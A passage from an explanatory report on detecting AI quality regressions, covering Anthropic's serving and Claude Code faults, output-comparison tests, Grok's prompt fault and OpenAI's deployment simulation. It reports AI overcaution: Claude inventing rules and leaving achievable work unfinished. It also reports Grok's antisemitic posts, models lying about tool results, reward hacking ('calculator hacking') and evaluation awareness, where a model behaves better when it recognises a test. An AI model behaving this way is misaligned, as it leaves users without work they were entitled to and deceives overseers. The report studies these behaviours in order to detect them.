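Because routing is sticky, splitting results by user also works. In the earlier example of 1,000 users with 50 requests each, the gate could flag anyone with at least 20 failed answers. On a healthy service, about one user would reach that number by chance. With eight fully affected users, the gate would flag about five users in total, even though the average pass rate had fallen by only 0.16 percentage points. This method requires grading each user's answers automatically, and it works poorly for people who send only a few requests.

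Anthropic could also have sent the same prompts to the same model on each platform and compared the answers. The corruption and sampling faults affected its own service but not Bedrock or Vertex AI, so those two platforms could have served as a control group.

Results can also be split by task. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of successive Claude models, functions for database queries and logins stayed stable, while tasks that required structured data changed more. An overall score would have combined the two. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The study suggests this may be a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but a single failure could equally be chance.

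Slicing reveals a fault only if the company has recorded the property that the fault depends on. The sampling fault depended on batch size and model configuration, so even a slice for TPU servers would have mixed good answers with bad ones. A useful record for each request would include the chip, server group, software version and batch size.

### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic's internal privacy controls made the faults harder to investigate. They limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those users haven't reported as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from examining the failures they needed in order to identify or reproduce the bugs.

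The conflict between debugging and user privacy is hardest to avoid for a fault like the one in the sampling code. An engineer cannot tell which operation failed from the complaint "Claude got worse this week" alone, and an invented prompt may never trigger the same error. But people give Claude confidential code and personal problems, and letting engineers read all of it would put users' privacy at risk.

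Engineers can look for serving faults without reading private conversations. They can check routing records for short requests sent to long-context servers, or have a program count unexpected characters and keep only the total. They can also send their own prompts to the live servers and read the answers. The rate of a fault is easy to calculate from these tests, but the prompts may not resemble the requests that fail. Users can also choose to submit bad answers, but those who do aren't a random sample, so their reports can't give the rate of a fault.

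### Comparing outputs with a trusted reference

Marking an answer as pass or fail discards most of the information in it. Other tests compare output distributions, meaning how often a model produces each possible output. Researchers developed many of these tests for customers who suspect that a provider has swapped or altered a model, but a provider could also run them on its own servers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under test. They measured the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. With *x* and *x′* as two answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y′* as two from the service, the distance between the distributions is

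D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. If both sources behave alike, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and D is zero. To decide whether a measured distance is larger than chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the versions that Meta had released.

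Later methods need less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. It could detect a change in a model after a single step of further training. But the method only works on services that reveal log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

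Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the answer to such a prompt switches between the two tokens, and even a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The standard test sends five of these prompts three times each. If the ties are even and the model hasn't changed, all three answers to a given prompt agree a quarter of the time, and they agree for all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000. If a change has broken every tie, they agree for all five prompts in every test.

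The next table shows the reported performance of each method, including two described below. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The yearly costs assume hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Material compared | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Median power of 77% | Under $1 per audit |
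| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | One token, 15 times | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year |
| Multiple-choice fingerprints | 250 short answers | Over 99.5% correct for four models | $0.003–0.048 per audit |
| Replay with the same seed | Every token in an answer | Near-perfect for heavy compression within 300 tokens | A second pass through a trusted copy |

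The detection figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than making a small adjustment to it. On the 2025 benchmark of small changes, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, while model equality testing scored only 0.670 and would have cost $146 a year.

### Would these tests have caught Anthropic's faults?

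If a cheap test sends its prompts through the ordinary router, correctly routed requests still dilute its results. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services by log probability, they compared blocks of 24 hourly readings. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, 82% of such blocks would contain no misrouted request. To avoid this, Anthropic would have had to test each group of servers directly, which a provider can do but a customer usually can't.

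Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tackled mixed traffic by estimating the share that comes from a different model. Their test asks 50 times for each of five simple choices, such as a number or colour, and records how often each option appears. If a share π of requests goes to another model, the expected distribution is

(1 − π) · reference + π · substitute

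and the tester looks for the substitute and the value of π that best explain the answers. In simulations with 2,500 answers, the typical error in π was below two percentage points. That is accurate enough to reveal a share of 16%, but it doesn't guarantee that a tester could tell 0.8% from zero. Anthropic's case would also be harder, because the misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4.

For the sampling fault, the place where a test reads the output matters. Log probabilities come from the model before the sampler chooses a token, so they can be perfectly normal while the sampler discards the likeliest choice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the chosen tokens. A sampler's random choices follow from a starting number called a seed, so a trusted copy with the same seed should almost always choose the same token. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched,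 and rounding explained the rest. For each token, the test calculates

δ = (ℓ[r] + T · g[r]) − (ℓ[s] + T · g[s])

where *r* is the token the trusted copy would choose, *s* is the token the service chose, ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, T is the temperature and *g* is the random noise set by the seed. The result is zero when the choices match and large when the service picked a token that should have lost clearly.

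Karvonen and colleagues tested this on a simulated bug that resembles Anthropic's. On 1% of tokens, the sampler chose at random, regardless of the model's scores, from the two most likely tokens in one version and the 32 most likely in the other. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test detected both versions from modest samples. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average of δ could not distinguish the two-token version from normal differences between types of chip, but giving more weight to rare large deviations restored detection. This matters for a company with three hardware platforms, because the more variation the test accepts as normal, the larger a fault has to be for the test to detect it.

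A provider can run this test on any model it owns, but an outsider needs a trusted copy of the model. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also needs a trusted copy, which limits it to models whose weights are public.

### When a difference is not a harm

Comparing output distributions can show that outputs have changed, but not that they have got worse. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 800 short requests to commercial services and combined the evidence with a form of sequential testing (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). In December 2025, their monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The switch may not have made any answers worse.

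Small changes to settings can also set off an alarm. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, changes such as a neutral instruction or a shorter output limit often made GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash fail the test, although the models themselves were the same. Anthropic warned that its corrected sampler might include slightly different tokens near the probability threshold, so an accurate test might have flagged the fix as well as the fault.

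Designers can make a test less sensitive to such changes. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time but a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. This makes it useful to a customer who suspects the model has been swapped, but poorly suited to Anthropic's problem, because all three faults left the model in place.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as one answering and the other declining. Engineers then inspect those requests. The measure misses answers that change from right to wrong without changing type, so correctness must be checked separately.

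A gate's response to a difference in outputs should depend on what the engineers meant to change. A new model should produce different outputs, so a significant difference is weak evidence about its quality. A load-balancing change should not affect outputs, so a clear difference is a good reason to hold the rollout until someone has explained it.

### Anthropic's remedies

Besides fixing the routing, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also moved more of the calculation to 32-bit numbers and began working with the compiler's developers on the underlying bug. Its wider measures concern detection:

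- The deployment process now includes tests for unexpected characters.
- Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations to tell working implementations from broken ones.
- It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on live production systems.
- It planned tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy.

Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because their examples had helped it to isolate the faults.

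Continuous evaluation addresses the most important gap, since it would also cover days when nobody releases a model. Its value depends on where the prompts go. If Anthropic sent 1,000 test prompts through the normal router during the first weeks of the routing fault, only about eight would reach the wrong servers. With the 20-point drop assumed earlier, those eight would produce between one and two extra failures. Sending 79 prompts to each type of server would be a far better use of the same number of prompts. Anthropic's report doesn't specify how it distributes the prompts, or whether a poor result automatically stops a change.

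Prompts sent straight to the model servers also bypass the product that people use. They would not pass through Claude Code's system prompt, default settings or harness, where Anthropic found its next set of faults in 2026.

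## Changes to prompts, defaults and conversation history, 2025 to 2026

A fault in an assistant's instructions, default settings or conversation history can make its answers worse even when the model's weights and the servers stay the same.

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, had such a fault in July 2025. On 8 July it posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the model had added outdated instructions to what Grok received. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to reinforce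 it. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours later.

xAI's full statement, reposted in *groks instructies*, describes the company's release checks. xAI first tests a new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests them together with the system prompt. But the July update did not involve a new model, and the statement doesn't make clear whether the update went through any of these tests or reached a small group first. Members of Congress asked xAI what testing precedes a Grok update in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) and requested answers by 11 August. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but had given no details.

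The outdated lines may not be the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI didn't mention that change in its statement, so it is unclear whether the two sets of instructions did more harm together than either would have alone.

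### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Code gives far more detail about how faults got past the company's checks. It traces weeks of complaints to three changes.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Checks it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Internal evaluations, which showed a slight loss of quality |
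| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of internal testing |

The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model.

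#### The effort setting: a known trade-off

The effort setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Anthropic had set the default to high in February, but some users then waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company lowered the default to medium.

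The evaluations therefore detected the loss, and Anthropic judged it worth the extra speed. But as with the routing fault of 2025, a small average loss can mean a large loss for some users. For example, if a fifth of tasks are hard and medium effort lowers the success rate by ten percentage points on those tasks alone, the overall rate falls by two points.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed out that a dialog had announced the change and let users opt out. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium effort. That is weak evidence that they preferred it, because many people never change a default. Anthropic restored the high default after 34 days, when more customers had said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

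#### The history bug: an hour's pause and two hidden conditions

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save computation, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, and discard it after a period of inactivity. When the user sends another message, the servers must process the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Cherny explained that reprocessing 900,000 tokens of history could use up a significant part of a user's allowance.

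To reduce costs, Anthropic intended to delete Claude's old reasoning only once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug also deleted Claude's reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

Human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product all failed to reveal the bug. A test could trigger it only by leaving a session idle for over an hour or simulating that gap. Even then, the first deletion was intended, so a test that sent only one message after the gap would have shown correct behaviour.

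Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, involving message queues, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

These idle sessions are ordinary for some customers, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison had 11 open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

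Each deletion changed the conversation history, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to reprocess more of the conversation. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A gate that compared cache misses, an ordinary system metric, in resumed sessions between the canary and the control group could have caught the bug without evaluating the model's answers.

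Conversation history is easy to damage because several features depend on it. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) describes a similar flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant. When a conversation gets too long, Gemini CLI replaces it with a summary in a fixed format. In the February 2026 code, that format had no place for preferences the user had asked the assistant to save, so they would disappear from the history. Saving and summarising each worked as designed, and separate tests of the two would have passed. Mason found the flaw by analysing the code and instructions, and did not measure how often users lost saved preferences.

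#### The length limit: a loss the first evaluations missed

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. When Anthropic launched the model on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

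The original evaluations may have lacked the kind of task that the line affected, or they may have been too small. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, a gate would need about 2,900 attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it at a 5% false-positive rate. Running both prompts on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task takes less data, because differences in difficulty cancel out. For example, if the new prompt turns 6% of tasks from a pass to a fail and 3% from a fail to a pass, about 780 tasks are enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and engineering practice, also recommends this kind of comparison.

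The 3% drop could be due to chance. Anthropic does not say how large the evaluation was or how many others it ran, and if it ran many, some would show drops by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, but both probably answered the same questions, so the two results may not be independent.

InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic removed the length limit. The user wrote a workaround that improved Claude's output, and InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five suspected problems at once, so the improvement can't show that the length limit was responsible.

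### What ablation can and can't find

Anthropic found the effect of the length limit through ablation, in which engineers delete one line of the prompt, rerun the same evaluation to measure the change in the score, and restore the line before testing the next. xAI used the same approach to find the three harmful lines in Grok's instructions, according to the passage that Willison (2025) reproduced.

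The effect of each line in a prompt depends on which other lines are present. A hypothetical programming assistant solves 80% of its tasks until its developers add two instructions, "keep text between steps under 25 words" and "do not create planning files". With only the length limit, it could write its plan in a file, and with only the ban on files, it could write the plan in the conversation. With both, it has nowhere to write a full plan, and its score falls to 74%.

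Repeated instructions cause a different problem. For example, "answer in under 100 words" and "be as brief as possible" might each lower the score to 74% on their own, and using both might not lower it any further.

| Instructions in the prompt | Score with the planning pair | Score with the brevity pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| First only | 80% | 74% |
| Second only | 80% | 74% |
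| Both | 74% | 74% |

If the developers test each planning instruction separately before adding it, they will find no harm. Ablating the finished prompt reveals the problem, because deleting either line brings the score back to 80%. But ablation fails for the brevity pair, because when either line is deleted the other stays in force. The score therefore stays at 74%, and both lines look harmless.

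The interaction between two lines is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

The interaction is 74 − 80 − 80 + 80 = −6 points for the planning pair and 74 − 74 − 74 + 80 = +6 points for the brevity pair. An interaction of zero means that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

Anthropic says that its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it does not identify. Claude Code's system prompt contained rules that could interact. Mason divided a February 2026 version into 56 blocks and found 13 cases of overlapping rules, usually with slightly different wording. A test that removed one copy of such a rule could easily show no effect. He also found four direct contradictions, such as instructions to always use a to-do list tool and to never use it when saving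 code.

Testing every combination of 56 blocks would take about 72 quadrillion evaluations, and testing every pair would take 1,540. Mason's method narrowed these pairs to between 100 and 200 that deserved a closer look, which would be a practical number to test live. The method can't replace live tests, because the model may handle a contradiction without trouble. Mason also labelled the patterns himself, and no second person checked them.

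Another problem with ablation is that deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which may improve results whatever the line said. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this on 62 cases in which old transcripts containing instruction-like text seemed to be making a coding agent worse. Deleting those lines added an average of 0.60 successful runs out of four, but deleting an equal number of other lines added 0.48, so the experiment could not show that the instructions themselves caused the harm. Engineers who ablate a prompt need the same kind of control.

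Results may not carry over to another model or task either. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested 360 configurations for writing code and found that more specific instructions did not steadily improve the results. Changes to the system prompt also affected Java programs much more than Python programs.

### Why overlapping faults looked like random variation

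Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The next table follows three imaginary users of Opus 4.6 and leaves out the days on which Anthropic made each change.

| Dates in 2026 | Claude Code, default effort, no long breaks | Claude Code, high effort, long breaks | API, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
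| 5–25 March | Worse | Normal | Normal |
| 27 March–6 April | Worse | Worse | Normal |
| 8–9 April | Normal | Worse | Normal |
| 11–15 April | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 17–19 April | Worse | Worse | Normal |

On 8 April, one Claude Code user would say the product had recovered, while another would say it was still forgetting things. A developer who tried to reproduce either user's complaint through the API would find nothing wrong. The total number of complaints would rise and fall without matching any single release.

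A canary for the history change could not have revealed the harm from the effort change, because its control group would already have had the lower effort setting. A small group kept on older defaults for several weeks would have been a better reference.

Companies can also assign each change to users independently and at random. If half the users get change A and a separately chosen half get change B, a quarter get both and a quarter get neither. Comparing everyone who has A with everyone who doesn't gives the average effect of A, because B is equally common in both groups. Comparing all four combinations can also show whether A's effect depends on B, but detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size.

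Counting an assistant's actions can also help detect behavioural changes. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude more often edited code without researching it first. A gate can count file reads before each edit in every session without grading the result. Laurenzo also found less reasoning, but this is harder to interpret because Anthropic had changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning.

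### Which remedy would have caught which fault?

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make Claude less intelligent, and said more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code. The table gives a judgement of how well each of these measures, and an improved code review tool, would have worked against the three faults.

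| Remedy | Lower default effort | History bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of every prompt change | No, the prompt did not change | No, the prompt did not change | Probably |
| Soak period and gradual rollout | Only with a limit on the acceptable loss | Probably, if the gate examined resumed sessions separately | Possibly, with enough graded sessions |
| Staff on the public version | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely, because a 3% drop is hard to notice |
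| Automated code review with more context | No, the code worked as intended | Probably | No |

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for two of these. The broader evaluations found the drop caused by the length limit. Opus 4.7 found the history bug when Anthropic gave it the original code change and the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. But that was one known bug, so the result doesn't show how many others the reviewer would find or how often it would raise a false alarm. Using the public version would have removed the internal queue experiment that helped hide the bug, but not the display change that also hid it.

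Anthropic also told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. This rule would have kept a length limit written for Opus 4.7 from affecting users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

A soak period would have helped little with the effort setting unless Anthropic had decided beforehand how much quality it would give up for speed. Users complained soon after the change, but Anthropic kept it for over a month. For the history bug, a one-day soak would have given many users time to pause for an hour and return. The length limit affected users immediately, but only slightly, and judging whether a live programming session succeeded is harder than scoring a prepared task.

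Anthropic releases Claude Code too often to soak every version for long. The *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 public versions between 20 April and 18 September 2026, nearly one a day. If each had a one-week soak, about six would be on trial at any time, and their effects could overlap again. Anthropic can instead put a risky change behind a switch, turn it on for a few users and keep shipping ordinary updates to everyone.

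Someone still has to recognise a change as risky. Anthropic introduced the history change to save time and computing, and it had treated its 2025 load-balancing change as routine. A safer rule would require a soak period for any change to what the model reads or how much it reasons, whatever its purpose.

### Evidence since April 2026

Anthropic has since made Claude Code's system prompt much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an employee, Tariq Shihipar, who says that the Fable 5 class of models works better with a smaller prompt. Removing 80% of the lines also removes about 96% of the pairs of lines that could interact. But the cut is itself a major prompt change, and The Decoder gives no evaluation results for it.

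The company also relies heavily on automated code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the product's code and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team says it still lacks a control it needs. The number of review rounds doesn't measure how many faults like the history bug reviews catch.

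In November 2026, users again complained that Claude was obstructing long projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that Claude was trained to sabotage work and blamed some of the problems on excessive caution. During a long task, Claude can make up extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work.

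A Russian report on the same dispute, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), adds results from Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos 5.2. In repeated programming tests, the model left achievable work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Further tests showed that changing the instructions and harness could reduce these early stops. Anthropic's evaluations can therefore measure such failures, though the report does not say whether the results delayed a release.

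The same report describes how Anthropic deliberately limited Claude's help with developing advanced language models for the first two days after Fable 5's launch in June, without telling the affected users. The possible methods included altering prompts and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the limits applied to about 0.03% of traffic, and it withdrew them on 10 June. The change worked as intended, so a health gate would have had no fault to detect.

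These accounts don't show whether the April remedies worked. Showing that would require a record of which changes the new checks stopped, how many of those were harmful, and which faults reached users anyway. Anthropic still depends on people noticing problems. In November, Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers so that the company could investigate.

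## Tests designed around behaviour, 2026

In most of the cases so far, the company learned of a behavioural regression from its users. Conversation replay lets a company look for one before any user has the new version. The candidate model writes the next response in past conversations, and the company counts how often that response is bad. OpenAI introduced its form of this test, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full method and results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

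### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed account identifiers and personal details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest, including the old model's response.
2. The candidate model writes a new response, in conditions as close to the live service as OpenAI can make them.
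3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed behaviour, a grader (a model judge with a fixed prompt) classifies every response. The share it flags is the forecast of the live rate.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on live traffic and compares the rates.

Random sampling makes the result a forecast. A model that fails 5% of prompts chosen for their difficulty might fail one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million.

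The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven concern disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Williams and colleagues studied the earlier releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The published accuracy figures are for this second set.

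### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI measures error as a factor, so forecasting 10 cases when there are 15 counts the same as forecasting 15 when there are 10. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The table gives six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
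| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The forecast that lies about tools would triple was almost exactly right, and a company that saw it before release could have investigated. The forecast for emotional reliance gave no such warning, although the rate after release was two and a half times what it had been before.

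OpenAI's main result covers 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%).

Three of the existing test's six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer on that topic in the test, and Williams and colleagues count such a tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the existing test got 7, but the sample is too small to show how much better the simulation is. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted 8 directions correctly and the existing test 9, so neither did much better than chance.

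A company could also assume that each behaviour will stay as common as it was. OpenAI's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this assumption across all 20 behaviours, but the results did not support that hypothesis. The simulation's forecasts were closer than the assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, a company only learns after the release which rates changed. The assumption of no change is also bound to do badly on those 11, because it is off by at least a factor of 1.5 on each.

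The simulation is still useful for a health gate, which is meant to catch large changes. But with errors of this size, a forecast rise is a better reason to hold the release and read the flagged responses than to cancel the release automatically. Even when the forecast is reassuring, the rollout still needs a canary and a control group. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this.

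To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates, but the replayed rates differed. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the replays ran through different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since corrected. A replay that bypasses the live servers could also miss serving faults like the ones Anthropic had in 2025.

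### Calculator hacking, a behaviour nobody had listed

The audit in the third step has had one success so far: it found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

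After GPT-5.1's release, Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 rollout and found calculator hacking. They conclude that the audit would have found it before release. However, calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so the result is little evidence that the audit would find rarer ones. Detecting a behaviour also does not guarantee an accurate forecast of it, since calculator hacking later produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

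An audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit always finds a behaviour that appears ten or more times, and one retrospective success is weak support for that assumption.

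The audit also looked only for misalignment, so a harmless but irritating habit, like the goblins in GPT-5.1, might not have counted. The 20 listed behaviours do not include flattery in general, which was the fault in the GPT-4o update. Replay could have measured flattery before that release, but only if OpenAI had written a grader for it.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, may behave better when it recognises one. Its score then overstates how well it will treat users. Replay uses real conversations, so it should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

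Williams and colleagues compared live conversations, replays and conventional tests, all with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to label each conversation as real use or a test. They also used monitors to check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers will judge it.

| Measure | Live traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
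|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |

The clues in conventional tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In live traffic, the labels were mostly wrong about people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

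These results show the clearest advantage of replay over conventional tests. They don't prove that the model behaves identically in both settings, and the last two measures miss any awareness that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. But a model may act honestly in a prepared test because it recognises the test, and replay greatly reduces that concern.

Tests are harder to make realistic when the model uses tools. An unreleased coding agent can't safely act on live systems, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

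### What old conversations leave out

#### Users react to what the model said before

Like shadow traffic, replay tests each of the new model's responses in a conversation that the old model shaped, so it can't show how users would react to the new model.

Here is an invented example. A new model endorses a user's false belief 1% of the time if its previous reply was neutral. Once it has endorsed the belief, the user returns with a stronger version, and the model endorses that 90% of the time. The old model never endorsed false beliefs, so every replayed conversation has a neutral history and the forecast is 1%. In long live conversations, the rate *p* settles where

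p = 0.01 · (1 − p) + 0.9 · p

which gives about 9%. The forecast is right about the first response and wrong by a factor of nine about long conversations.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that such effects were modest in its own releases. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. In the worst cases, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's also made much less difference than the mismatch with the live service. Both findings come from closely related models that behave similarly, so they are less reassuring about an update that makes a model much more agreeable, because one agreeable reply can lead to more.

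#### New uses and missing users

Old logs can't contain requests to use a feature that didn't exist when they were recorded, such as a new tool that reads bank statements. A more capable model may also attract harder or riskier requests than those in the logs.

Some existing uses are missing too, because the ChatGPT study left out business accounts, developers who use the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may have the most sensitive problems, and the forecasts don't cover how the model treats them.

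#### The grader has to recognise the behaviour

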